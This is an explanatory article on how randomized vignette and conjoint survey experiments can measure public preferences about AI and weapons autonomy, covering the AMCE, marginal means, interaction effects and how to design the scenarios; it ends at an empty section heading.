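# Measuring public preferences about AI autonomy with randomized scenarios

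## Why ordinary polls mix autonomy with other concerns

AI autonomy is how far a system selects and carries out an action without a human deciding or approving it. To study what the public thinks of it, some researchers describe imagined uses of AI to survey respondents and randomly vary who makes the decision, what the mission is, who or what the target is, and how well the system works. They want to know whether people object to machine autonomy itself or to problems they expect to come with it, such as mistakes and civilian deaths. Most of this research is about weapons, but some is about civilian decisions.

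An ordinary poll question has trouble telling these objections apart. In February 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 1,976 US adults how concerned they were about "AI-controlled weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement". According to Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 54% were "very concerned". Suppose the company had asked for a plain yes or no to such weapons. A "no" could come from someone who:

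- doesn't want machines to decide whom to kill;
- dislikes weapons, and would say no to a missile with a human at the controls as well;
- has a particular war in mind and opposes it;
- expects the machine to make errors, and might say yes to one that made fewer.

People worry about machines for several reasons. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experimental study of attitudes to "killer robots", distinguishes fear of accidents, worry about who answers for a bad outcome, and the feeling that automated killing is undignified.

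This problem arises in practice. Morning Consult also asked about five other uses of AI, and between 53% and 56% of respondents were "very concerned" about each. The share was 56% for misinformation, 54% for secret tracking of people's online activity and 53% for other nations' military use of AI against the United States, an item that doesn't address whether a human approves each shot. With a margin of error of two points, these answers don't show that Americans worry more about weapons firing without human approval than about the other things AI might do.

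### The 2013 benchmark

Researchers compare later results with those in *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), which reports a survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter. YouGov put the questions to 1,000 Americans in May 2013. Carpenter first told respondents that humans pilot drones remotely but that several nations were developing weapons able to make targeting and firing decisions independently. Carpenter then asked how they felt about the trend toward using completely autonomous weapons in war. Thirty-nine percent were strongly opposed and 16% somewhat opposed, for the usually cited total of 55%. Another 26% were in favor and 18% were not sure.

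Carpenter also asked people to explain their views, and described a first coding of about 500 explanations in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter?*. Opponents most often said that machines can't match human judgment of a situation. Others mentioned accountability, empathy or machine error, and many simply found the idea terrifying or repulsive. Carpenter thought these answers reflected an underlying feeling that some acts should be left to humans. That may be right, but the most common reason is ambiguous. It could be a principle, or it could be a prediction about performance that a good enough machine would prove wrong.

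Carpenter varied the label: half the sample read about "robotic weapons" and the other half about "lethal robots". The answers hardly differed, so the scary label didn't raise opposition by more than about six points, the smallest difference that a comparison of two groups of 500 can detect. But both versions described a weapon used in war with no human in the decision, so changing the label didn't separate autonomy from the other concerns.

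In a 2016 exchange with Carpenter, partly about what such surveys can show about the "public conscience" in the law of war, the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that questions about autonomous weapons conflate views on autonomy with views on weapons. Someone who opposes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too, because they are weapons. Horowitz, whose own experiment had found similar opposition before any framing, did not doubt that the opposition existed, but he questioned whether people were objecting to autonomy or to weapons in general.

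Suppose that in one country, 55% of people object to any armed drone, with or without a human operator. In a second country, nobody objects to an armed drone with an operator in charge, but 55% object to one without an operator. Carpenter's question would show 55% opposition in both countries. A government promise to keep a human in charge would satisfy all the objectors in the second country but none in the first.

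### What the 2026 polls asked

Pollsters asked about human control of AI several times in 2026, and large majorities wanted it. In Morning Consult's survey, 79% said that the final decision to use lethal force should always rest with a human, and 75% said that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. If everyone in the sample answered both questions, at least 54% must have said both, which is at least two-thirds of those who want a human to decide. Their support for human control may therefore depend on AI being unreliable for now, even though the statement they chose says "always". Morning Consult reported no question on whether people would still want a human to decide if the AI were reliable.

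In September, AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 US adults about AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Those answer categories appear in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Respondents could interpret "human control" in very different ways. One may picture an operator approving each shot a weapon fires, another a law on AI companies, and a third a machine that nobody can switch off.

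In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,397 adults answered more specific questions in March. Asked "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?", 36% were in support and 51% were opposed. For military surveillance, 45% were in support and 44% were opposed. People evidently care what the AI is used for. Neither question specified whether a person checks the AI's work, so the gap could reflect objections to killing, a guess that mistakes in surveillance do less harm, or a guess that humans have less say over targeting.

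In the same poll, Quinnipiac came closer to holding performance fixed by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted a combination of AI and a human, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. These answers may show that people want a human involved even when the AI is more accurate, but they may also reflect a reasonable belief that a doctor and an AI together catch more than either does alone. The question gave no accuracy for the pair.

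Two other polls suggest that much of the unease about AI isn't about autonomy. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults that offered more than one degree of autonomy. Asked about hiring, lending, college places, parole and who gets a medical procedure first, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide without human supervision. About a third (34%) would let it assist with hiring, and 26% with parole. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, didn't want AI involved at all, so giving a human the final decision would not be enough for roughly half the sample.

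### Four degrees of autonomy

The phrase "without human involvement" is also vague, since humans build, launch and aim every weapon in some sense. It helps to distinguish four degrees of involvement, using the example of a drone that an army sends to find an enemy missile launcher.

With decision support, software analyzes the drone's video and marks a truck as a probable launcher, and the operator decides whether to attack, aims and fires. With human approval, often called having a human "in the loop", the drone picks the launcher and prepares the attack, but fires only if the operator agrees. With human supervision, called having a human "on the loop", the drone picks the launcher and attacks on its own while an operator watches and can call it off. With full autonomy, the drone searches, chooses and attacks after launch, and no operator steps in.

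Official usage of these words differs from everyday usage. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that this includes weapons that an operator supervises. The directive therefore treats both supervised and fully autonomous drones as autonomous weapons, though a poll respondent may well think of a supervised drone as under human control. Specialists make mistakes too. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and think tanks often cite a nonexistent US requirement for a human in the loop.

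The type of machine also doesn't determine how much autonomy it has in use. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each attack. A survey question that only names a type of drone, or just mentions "AI", therefore leaves respondents to assume a degree of autonomy.

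One remedy is to ask about several uses and spell out each one. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, did this with 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and in how much the AI decides. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation rose, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country.

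That is better evidence than a single question, but everyone saw the same six descriptions, which differ in more than two ways. In the item for lethal decision support, AI identifies possible targets for future air strikes. In the item for full autonomy, a defense system finds enemy units during a battle and destroys them "without human intervention". The second item excludes humans, but it also describes live combat instead of planning, and a defensive action instead of an air strike. The non-lethal item at the same degree of automation, about drones that disrupt enemy communications, doesn't mention the absence of a human, so the only item that explicitly excludes humans also involves killing. This matters less for the researchers' main purpose of learning what kinds of people support military AI, but it means that comparing the items can't isolate the effect of autonomy.

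### Attributes, levels and profiles

An experimenter who wants that effect starts by breaking the scenario into attributes. An attribute is a feature that varies, such as the mission, and a level is one of the values it can take, such as surveillance. A small design for the drone might look like this:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who decides | Operator decides with software's advice; drone waits for approval; drone acts but operator can stop it; drone acts and no operator can stop it |
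| Mission | Film the target; destroy the target |
| Target | Radar station with no crew; group of enemy soldiers |
| Chance of completing the mission | 70%; 90% |

The last attribute is effectiveness, meaning how likely the system is to achieve its mission. It is separate from accuracy and civilian harm, since a drone could destroy every radar station on its list and still kill bystanders each time. A profile is one complete combination of levels, and this design has 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 of them. In random assignment, a computer draws the levels by chance for each respondent.

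Researchers present profiles in two main ways. In a factorial vignette experiment, the respondent reads a short written scenario:

> The armed forces send a drone to find and destroy a radar station that has no crew. The drone picks out the target and acts on its own, but an operator is watching and can stop it. The drone has a 90% chance of completing the mission. How strongly do you approve or disapprove of this use?

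A conjoint experiment usually puts the same information in a table, often next to a second profile. Drone A here is the drone from the vignette:

| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Drone acts but operator can stop it | Drone waits for approval |
| Mission | Destroy the target | Film the target |
| Target | Radar station with no crew | Group of enemy soldiers |
| Chance of completing the mission | 90% | 70% |

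The respondent rates the drones or picks the one the armed forces should use, then gets a new pair, for several rounds. The table makes the comparison explicit, and the repeated rounds provide many answers from each person. The vignette reads more like a news item and lets people react to a single use. Someone who would ban both drones can say so in response to the vignette, but has to pick one in the conjoint if it only asks which drone to use.

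### What random assignment guarantees

If the computer draws each attribute separately, the stated attributes are statistically independent. The chance of reading about full autonomy is one in four whether the mission is to film or to destroy. Suppose 3,200 people read one vignette each. About 800 read about full autonomy and about 800 about human approval, and in both groups roughly 400 read about a mission to destroy. If approval is ten points lower under full autonomy, a difference in missions can't explain the gap, as it could with a fixed list of uses.

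The random draw also doesn't depend on respondents' own traits. Jungherr and colleagues found more support for military AI among hawkish respondents and among those who see AI as beneficial. Random assignment spreads such people across the groups in similar proportions. It does the same for traits that nobody measured, such as having recently watched a film about robots. This balance holds on average, and the chance differences that remain tend to shrink as the sample grows.

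An experiment of this kind would distinguish the two imaginary countries. In the country where people object to armed drones as such, 55% would oppose a drone that destroys its target, whether or not an operator approves the attack. In the country where people object to the operator's absence, opposition would be zero if an operator approves the attack and 55% if none does.

The computer randomizes only the features stated in the scenario. A respondent who reads that no operator can stop the drone may also assume that more civilians will die. Varying autonomy and civilian deaths separately in the text may therefore not fully separate respondents' preferences about the two.

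## Choosing the quantity to estimate

Once the answers are in, researchers have an average response to each profile and must decide how to summarize those averages. Their choice can make the effect of autonomy look large or small. Suppose that each respondent reads about one military use of AI and says whether they approve of it. The use is either surveillance or a strike, and either a human controls it or the system acts autonomously. Here are some invented approval rates:

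| | Surveillance | Strike |
|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled | 80% | 60% |
| Autonomous | 76% | 40% |

Autonomy lowers approval by 4 points for surveillance and 20 points for strikes, so "the effect of autonomy" could mean either number or some average of the two.

### Average effects, average levels and interactions

The usual summary is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). It is the average change in the response when one attribute changes level, averaged over the other attributes. To get the AMCE of autonomy, take its effect within each mission and weight each mission by how often it occurs:

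> AMCE = p(surveillance) × (76 − 80) + p(strike) × (40 − 60)

If the two missions are equally common, this comes to (−4 − 20) / 2 = −12 points.

For an experiment with more attributes, write Y(a, r) for the average response to a profile that has level a of the attribute of interest and some combination r of levels of all the others. Let p(r) be the probability of that combination. The AMCE of changing the attribute from a₀ to a₁ is then

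> AMCE = Σ p(r) × [Y(a₁, r) − Y(a₀, r)]

where the sum runs over every combination r. If respondents choose between two profiles instead of rating one, Y is the probability that they choose the profile. In that case the average also runs over the attributes of the competing profile, as the definition in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) makes explicit.

A marginal mean is simpler. It is the average response to all profiles that contain a given level:

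> MM(a) = Σ p(r) × Y(a, r)

With equal weights, the marginal mean is (80 + 60) / 2 = 70% for human control and (76 + 40) / 2 = 58% for autonomy. The difference is −12 percentage points, the same as the AMCE. You can calculate the AMCE from the marginal means, as *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) points out, but you can't calculate the marginal means from the AMCE alone. A fall from 70% to 58% gives the same AMCE as a fall from 32% to 20%, though a government would probably react to them differently.

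Neither summary shows that autonomy matters five times as much for strikes as for surveillance. For that, researchers estimate the interaction effect, the amount by which one attribute's effect changes with the level of another:

> Interaction = (40 − 60) − (76 − 80) = −16 points

If the scenario has further attributes, Hainmueller and colleagues average this difference over them, as they do for the AMCE. The interaction is the same whichever attribute one starts from. Changing surveillance to a strike lowers approval by 20 points when a human is in control and by 36 when the system is autonomous, so the difference is again 16 points. One therefore can't tell from the data whether killing makes autonomy more objectionable or autonomy makes killing more objectionable, because these are two descriptions of the same pattern.

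The interaction is often the most interesting number for this topic. If people objected to a machine deciding regardless of what it decides, autonomy should reduce approval about as much for surveillance as for strikes. An interaction of −16 suggests that people object to autonomy mostly in strikes, though the objection could come from either principle or fear of mistakes.

Interactions are also harder to estimate than average effects. With 800 people reading each of the four versions, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 points for the AMCE and about 6 points for the interaction. A survey of that size could easily miss an interaction of 5 points, so a statistically insignificant result isn't evidence that the mission makes no difference. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint experiment, addresses this with an equivalence test. The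 researchers set in advance the largest change in an attribute's effect that they would consider negligible, then tested whether the data ruled out anything larger. They also caution that an interaction depends on the reference levels. Comparing full autonomy with human approval may give a different interaction from comparing it with human supervision.

### What the formulas assume

Each respondent in the example reads only one of the four versions, so the formulas rely on random assignment to make the four groups comparable. Hainmueller and colleagues set out the assumptions under which averages from such data can be used to estimate the AMCE and the interaction.

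They assume that a respondent's answer to one task doesn't depend on the other tasks. This would fail if someone who had just read about a strike that killed forty civilians judged the next drone more leniently by comparison. They also assume that answers don't depend on which profile appears on the left and which on the right. Researchers can partly test both assumptions by comparing the first task with later ones and the left column with the right. An experiment in which each person reads a single vignette doesn't need either assumption. Researchers must also draw the profiles at random and give every combination of interest some chance of appearing. Marginal means need the same assumptions if researchers interpret them as the approval that a level would get from the whole population.

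One person's answers to several tasks tend to resemble each other, so Hainmueller and colleagues recommend clustering standard errors by respondent. If 500 people each rate ten drones, treating the ratings as if they came from 5,000 independent people can badly misstate the uncertainty.

Leaving out some combinations can also change the estimate. If the computer draws autonomy independently of everything else, the AMCE is average approval of autonomous uses minus average approval of human-controlled ones. Suppose the researcher adds a third mission, shooting down missiles that arrive too fast for a human to approve each shot. The design includes only the autonomous version of this mission, and 90% approve of it. With the missions equally likely, average approval of autonomous uses rises to (76 + 40 + 90) / 3, or about 69%. Autonomy now appears to lower approval by about 1 point instead of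 12, even though opinions about surveillance and strikes haven't changed.

The remedy is to compare autonomous with human-controlled uses within each mission and then average the differences. This average excludes missile defense, because there is no human-controlled version to compare it with. Similarly, in an experiment on immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues didn't want respondents to read about doctors with no college education, so they estimated the effect of an immigrant's occupation only from comparisons that the design allowed.

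Even when all the assumptions hold, an AMCE is the effect of the words in the scenario, including the effect of anything people infer from those words.

### The mix of uses

The AMCE of −12 came from giving surveillance and strikes equal weight. If 90% of uses are surveillance, the AMCE is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.6 points. If 90% are strikes, it is −18.4. Public opinion is identical in both cases. More generally, if s is the share of uses that are strikes,

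> AMCE = −4 − 16 × s

The 16-point difference is the interaction effect. If the effect of autonomy had been −12 points for both missions, there would have been no interaction, and the AMCE would have been −12 for any mix of missions.

Political scientists have often paid little attention to the profile distribution, which is the set of probabilities of the possible profiles. *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) reviewed articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88% of them, the researchers made every level of each attribute equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their distribution.

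To see whether this mattered, de la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 respondents each chose between ten pairs of hypothetical candidates. With equal probabilities, being a woman barely changed a congressional candidate's chance of being chosen (an AMCE of −0.09 points). But equal probabilities produce many candidates unlike any real politician. When they reweighted the profiles to resemble members of the 115th Congress, being a woman hurt Republican candidates and helped Democratic ones. Reweighting changed little for presidential candidates, as expected from the formula above, because gender hardly interacted with their other attributes.

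Researchers can use a realistic distribution from the start by showing common profiles more often, or they can draw profiles uniformly and reweight the results later with a statistical model of the interactions. Reweighting gives less precise estimates but lets researchers try several distributions. Researchers who know how common each level is, but not how the attributes go together, can use a method from de la Cuesta and colleagues that assumes no interactions among three or more attributes.

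Unlike members of Congress, military uses of AI are hard to count, partly because armed forces keep many of them secret, and the mix may look quite different in five years. De la Cuesta and colleagues also allow for hypothetical distributions chosen for theoretical reasons, which seems more useful here. A researcher could report the effect of autonomy for a military that uses AI mostly for surveillance and for one that uses it mostly for attacks. With only two missions, it is simpler to report both effects, −4 and −20, and let readers apply their own weights.

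Hainmueller and colleagues recommended equal probabilities unless there is a strong reason to use others, because they worried that researchers might choose weights that exaggerate a result. The worry is reasonable, but equal weighting still depends on which levels the researcher lists. If surveillance is split into "surveillance by drone" and "surveillance by satellite", and the effect of autonomy is −4 points for each, the equally weighted AMCE shrinks from −12 to −9.3. A researcher who wanted a smaller effect could get one by adding harmless missions to the list.

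Mission and autonomy may also be correlated in practice. If 90% of a military's autonomous uses were surveillance and 90% of its human-controlled uses were strikes, average approval would be 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 40 = 72.4% for the autonomous uses and 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62% for the human-controlled uses. Autonomous uses would be 10.4 points more popular, even though autonomy lowers approval of both missions.

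The 10.4-point difference correctly describes how the public would feel about this military's two sets of uses, but it doesn't measure the effect of taking the human out of any of them. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) discusses the same issue in experiments about race, where researchers can hold a person's other attributes equal across races or let them differ as they do in the population. According to the paper, the second option requires data on how those attributes vary together within each race. The military equivalent would be data on the mix of missions among autonomous uses and, separately, among human-controlled ones. To find out whether people object to autonomy itself, researchers have to hold the mission equal.

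### Ratings and forced choices

So far respondents have approved or disapproved of one use at a time. In many conjoint experiments, respondents must choose between two, which changes what the AMCE and the marginal means measure.

Suppose the same people see two randomly chosen uses and must pick one. If they approve of only one, they pick it; otherwise they toss a coin. The chance that they pick a given use is 50% plus half the difference in approval between that use and its competitor. Average approval across the four uses is 64%, so respondents pick autonomous uses 50 + (58 − 64) / 2 = 47% of the time and human-controlled ones 53% of the time, and the AMCE is now −6.

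If all four approval rates were 30 points lower, at 50%, 46%, 30% and 10%, average approval of the autonomous uses would be only 28%, but the choices would still come out at 47% and 53%. Respondents have to pick exactly one of each pair, so the percentages always average 50%. Nobody could tell from such data whether the public accepts or rejects most military AI.

When respondents choose between a human-controlled use and an autonomous one, they pick the human-controlled use 56% of the time and the autonomous one 44%, a gap of 12 points. The AMCE of −6 is also easily mistaken for this gap, but it is smaller because half of the time an autonomous use competes with another autonomous use.

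Choices resemble some real decisions, such as elections or buying one drone instead of another. But *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) notes that forced choices give researchers less information than numerical ratings. Researchers can collect both. In the two experiments that Hainmueller and colleagues analyzed, one on presidential candidates and one on immigrants, respondents chose between two profiles and then rated each on a seven-point scale. Ratings are essential for autonomous weapons, since many people may want neither option.

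### Comparing autonomy with casualties

A researcher who varies both autonomy and civilian deaths will want to know which matters more. Hainmueller and colleagues say that one advantage of conjoint experiments is that they measure every attribute's effect on the same scale. But the sizes of the effects depend on which levels the researcher picked.

In the earlier strike example, approval is 60% with human control and 40% without. Suppose those figures are for strikes with no civilian deaths, and each expected death lowers approval by 4 points, whoever is in control. If the scenarios mention either zero or two deaths, the effect of deaths is −8 points and the effect of autonomy is −20, so the headline might be that the public cares more about autonomy than about casualties. If the scenarios mention either zero or ten deaths, the effect of deaths is −40 points and the headline reverses, even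 though respondents have the same opinions in both surveys.

The levels of autonomy raise the same problem. Going from human approval to human supervision is a smaller step than going from decision support to full autonomy, and will probably have a smaller effect. Researchers can calculate an effect per death if each additional death matters about equally, but autonomy has no such unit.

Respondents may also react to the range of values. Hainmueller and colleagues mention the "range effect" and the "number-of-levels effect", which are known problems with numerical attributes. For example, two deaths may seem like a lot to someone whose other scenarios all have zero, but very few to someone who has just read a scenario with ten.

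Autonomy lowers approval of a strike by 20 points and each death lowers it by 4, but we can't conclude that the public would accept five deaths to keep a human in control. As *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* warns, a comparison of attribute effects isn't a rate of substitution. The people who stop approving because a strike is autonomous may not be the people who stop approving because it kills civilians, and possibly nobody in the sample would trade one for the other. To find out, a researcher would have to offer respondents that trade, for example a choice between an autonomous strike with no expected deaths and a human-controlled strike with five.

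The claim that "casualties matter more than autonomy" is meaningful only if it specifies the levels being compared. Here, changing expected deaths from zero to ten lowered approval of a strike more than removing the operator did. That comparison is interesting only if the strikes a military would consider could realistically differ by ten deaths.

### Comparing groups of people

Researchers often want to know who objects to autonomy. Jungherr and colleagues found more support for military AI among hawkish respondents, so suppose that half of the sample are hawks and half are doves. Their average approval, with the two missions weighted equally, is:

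| | Hawks | Doves |
|---|---|---|
| Human-controlled | 85% | 55% |
| Autonomous | 65% | 51% |

These figures average to the earlier 70% and 58%. The AMCE of autonomy is −20 among hawks and −4 among doves. Hawks are less opposed to autonomous systems than doves, even though their AMCE is more negative: 65% of hawks approve of the average autonomous use, compared with 51% of doves. Hawks' approval falls more when the human is removed because they approve so widely of the human-controlled version.

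Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found this mistake in published work. Most published conjoint analyses, they wrote, use AMCEs to describe how favorable people are toward something, which often means comparing AMCEs between groups. Such comparisons depend on which level the researcher picks as the baseline, and that choice is often arbitrary. A third level of autonomy makes this easier to see:

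| | Hawks | Doves | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approves each action | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Human supervises | 67% | 55% | 12 |
| Fully autonomous | 65% | 51% | 14 |

With human approval as the baseline, full autonomy lowers the approval rate by 20 points among hawks and 4 among doves, so hawks look more sensitive. If the baseline is human supervision instead, the drop is only 2 points among hawks but still 4 among doves, which makes doves look more sensitive. The approval rates in the table don't depend on the baseline, and they are higher among hawks at every level of autonomy.

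Leeper and colleagues therefore recommend comparing groups by their marginal means. They also recommend an omnibus F-test, a single test of whether the groups differ on any of the levels, so that researchers don't pick out whichever difference happens to look large. AMCEs for each group are still the right quantity for a causal question, such as how much approval a government would lose among hawks by removing the operator, but they don't show which group likes autonomous systems more.

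More recent work on AI has followed this advice. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 14,239 respondents each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The paper reports marginal means in the main text and AMCEs in a supplement, and estimates both within each subgroup. It defines the subgroups by traits measured before the experiment, as Hainmueller and colleagues advise. If those traits were measured afterward, reading about an autonomous strike might change how hawkish people say they are.

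Marginal means don't make every comparison between groups valid. In a forced choice, hawks and doves both have to pick half of the profiles they see, so the overall difference in their support for military AI doesn't show up in the data. Researchers need ratings to compare how much military AI the two groups accept.

### Whether an AMCE shows what most people want

An AMCE of −12 doesn't mean that 12% of people object to autonomy. Even for strikes alone, where approval falls from 60% with a human in control to 40% without one, the share who turn against the strike because it is autonomous could be anything from 20% to 60%. It is 20% if nobody approves only of the autonomous version. It is 60% if nobody approves of both versions, in which case the other 40% approve only of the autonomous one. Both cases produce the same approval rates, and researchers can't distinguish them because each respondent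 reads only one version.

Marginal means can also be misleading. In the example, the 58% approval for autonomy is the average of 76% for surveillance and 40% for strikes. Most people don't approve of autonomous strikes, though the 58% might be read as showing that most people accept autonomous systems.

Political scientists have disputed how to interpret AMCEs from forced choices. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, showed that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what the majority prefers, even if every respondent is perfectly rational. They objected that researchers often treat AMCEs as measures of majority preference.

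A small example shows how this happens. One hundred people choose between drone programs that differ in who decides (a human or the system) and in effectiveness (a 70% or a 90% chance of completing the mission). Sixty of them care mainly about effectiveness, and if two programs are equally effective they slightly prefer the autonomous one. The other forty always want a human in control and consider effectiveness only after that. Their rankings are:

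| Rank | Sixty people | Forty people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Autonomous, 90% | Human, 90% |
| 2 | Human, 90% | Human, 70% |
| 3 | Autonomous, 70% | Autonomous, 90% |
| 4 | Human, 70% | Autonomous, 70% |

The experimenter draws both programs at random from these four, and respondents toss a coin if the two are identical. People then choose their favorite program 87.5% of the times it appears, their second choice 62.5%, their third 37.5% and their last 12.5%. Among the sixty, autonomous programs rank first and third, which averages 62.5%, while human-controlled ones average 37.5%. Autonomy therefore adds 25 points. Among the forty, autonomous programs average 25% and human-controlled ones 75%, so autonomy costs 50 points. The AMCE for everyone is

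> 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points

The AMCE is negative even though 60% of people would pick the autonomous program if the two were equally effective. The other 40% outweigh them because whether a program is autonomous determines more of their choices. With these rankings, any minority larger than a third would make the AMCE negative.

The inventors of the AMCE and another political scientist later defended it in a reply. They agreed that the AMCE combines the direction of people's preferences with their strength, but thought this was an advantage for studying elections. In an election that resembles the experiment, the AMCE is the attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. If the hundred people voted on randomly drawn pairs of programs, autonomous programs would average 47.5% of the vote and human-controlled ones 52.5%, which is the 5-point difference. Other kinds of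 averages also combine direction with strength. For example, a drug that saves a few lives can improve health on average even if most patients only get a headache from it.

They also argued that a majority's preference about a single attribute can be a poor guide to what happens. Most voters are right-handed and might slightly prefer a right-handed candidate if two candidates were otherwise identical. That preference would almost never decide an election, and the AMCE of handedness would be close to zero.

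They also warned against reading the AMCE as an effect on the chance of winning. In the drone example, autonomy lowers the average vote, yet autonomous programs win three of the four possible contests against human-controlled ones. They win those three by 60 votes to 40 and lose the fourth, in which the human-controlled program is more effective, by 100 to 0.

Both sides are right about the mathematics, so the choice depends on what a researcher wants to know. A defense ministry choosing between whole programs, which differ in effectiveness, cost and much else, might want the AMCE. Someone who wants to know whether most people would favor a law requiring human control, with everything else unchanged, needs the 60% figure, because an AMCE could mislead about which side is larger.

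Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, attributed the disagreement to researchers using conjoint experiments both to describe what people prefer and to estimate how an attribute affects the chance that they select a profile. The AMCE suits the second purpose. But none of the published conjoint studies Ganter reviewed was purely about selection, and most of the researchers were interested in preferences. Ganter proposed a different quantity for them, the "average component preference".

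In the drone example, part of the mismatch arises because half of an autonomous program's contests are against another autonomous program. Those contests provide no information about whether people prefer autonomy. Without them, autonomous programs get 45% of the choices instead of 47.5%. That describes preferences better, but it is still below 50% even though 60% of people prefer autonomy. The average component preference also combines the strength of preferences with their direction, so it can't be used to determine what a majority prefers either.

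By 2026 the same warning had appeared in research on AI. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* reports both AMCEs and marginal means and states that neither is a majority preference. To count how many people prefer a level, researchers would need to know each person's preference, and an ordinary conjoint experiment includes too few comparisons per person for that. The 2022 defense suggested asking people directly instead. A survey on drones, for example, could show everyone two programs that differ only in who decides and ask which they prefer, with "neither" as a possible answer.

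## Designing the scenarios and the sample

A real study needs more detail than the small drone design shown earlier. Here is a version with six attributes, three of them about the drone's performance:

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Who decides | (1) Software suggests targets. An operator picks one, sends the drone in and can stop it at any time. (2) The drone picks a target but goes ahead only if an operator approves. The operator can stop it at any time. (3) The drone picks a target and goes ahead without approval. An operator is watching and can stop it at any time. (4) The drone picks a target and goes ahead without approval. Nobody can stop it after launch. |
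| Mission | Defense: stop the target from attacking a base; Attack: strike the target inside enemy territory; Surveillance: follow and film the target with an unarmed drone |
| Target | Enemy soldiers; insurgents; enemy vehicles with nobody aboard |
| Chance of completing the mission | 70%; 90% |
| Chance of picking the wrong target | 1%; 10% |
| Likely civilian deaths, including any from mistakes | None; five |

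There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 288 possible profiles. As a vignette, one of them looks like this:

> The army sends a drone to stop a group of insurgents from attacking one of its bases. The drone picks a target and goes ahead without approval, but an operator is watching and can stop it at any time. There is a 90% chance that the drone will complete its mission and a 1% chance that it will pick the wrong target. The army expects no civilian deaths, even from mistakes.

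### Wording the levels

The first attribute avoids the words "autonomous", "in the loop" and "killer robot". Carpenter's experiment suggests that a frightening label does little to raise opposition, but labels also don't tell respondents who does what. Even specialists use them differently. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026), a survey of senior US military officers, uses "on the loop" for people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, which sounds more like decision support than human supervision. Ordinary respondents are unlikely to guess which meaning a researcher intends.

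Each step from level 1 to level 4 changes one thing. If approval fell only at the last step, a reliable way to call off the drone might satisfy most objectors. A study that compared only levels 1 and 4 couldn't show at which step approval fell. The phrase "goes ahead" is vague on purpose, because it has to apply to both filming and killing.

Performance is split into three attributes because a drone may fail to find its target, attack the wrong truck, or hit the right truck and kill people standing next to it. A single attribute called "accuracy" or "precision" would leave respondents to decide which of these failures it covers. Numbers also help, since respondents may interpret "high precision" differently. The numbers have to be compatible with each other. If picking the wrong target counts as failure, a drone with a 90% chance of success can have at most a 10% chance of picking the wrong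 target.

The deaths attribute includes deaths from mistakes, so that respondents don't add their own estimate to the stated number. With deaths held fixed, the effect of the wrong-target attribute shows how much people mind the mistake apart from the civilians it kills.

The mission and the target vary separately for a similar reason. Suppose a survey compares two scenarios, one about defending a base against crewless vehicles and one about hunting insurgents in a city. If people prefer the first, they may like defense, or they may only dislike killing people. The design above pairs each of the three missions with each of the three targets, so that these explanations can be told apart.

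The design still omits some attributes, such as the risk to the army's own soldiers. A respondent may assume that a fully autonomous drone keeps more of them out of danger, and the estimated effect of autonomy would then include the value of their safety. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2019), in *Conjoint Survey Experiments*, call this "masking". Adding attributes reduces it, but too many tempt people to answer carelessly. They cite evidence that online respondents can handle more than the ten attributes in their own example, so a researcher who expects soldiers' safety to matter could add it as a seventh attribute here.

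Other features can stay constant. Lushenko's scenarios vary nine attributes, but all begin with a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against a "peer adversary". This opening stops respondents from imagining different wars, but it also limits the results to that kind of war.

### Fixed text, vignette or table

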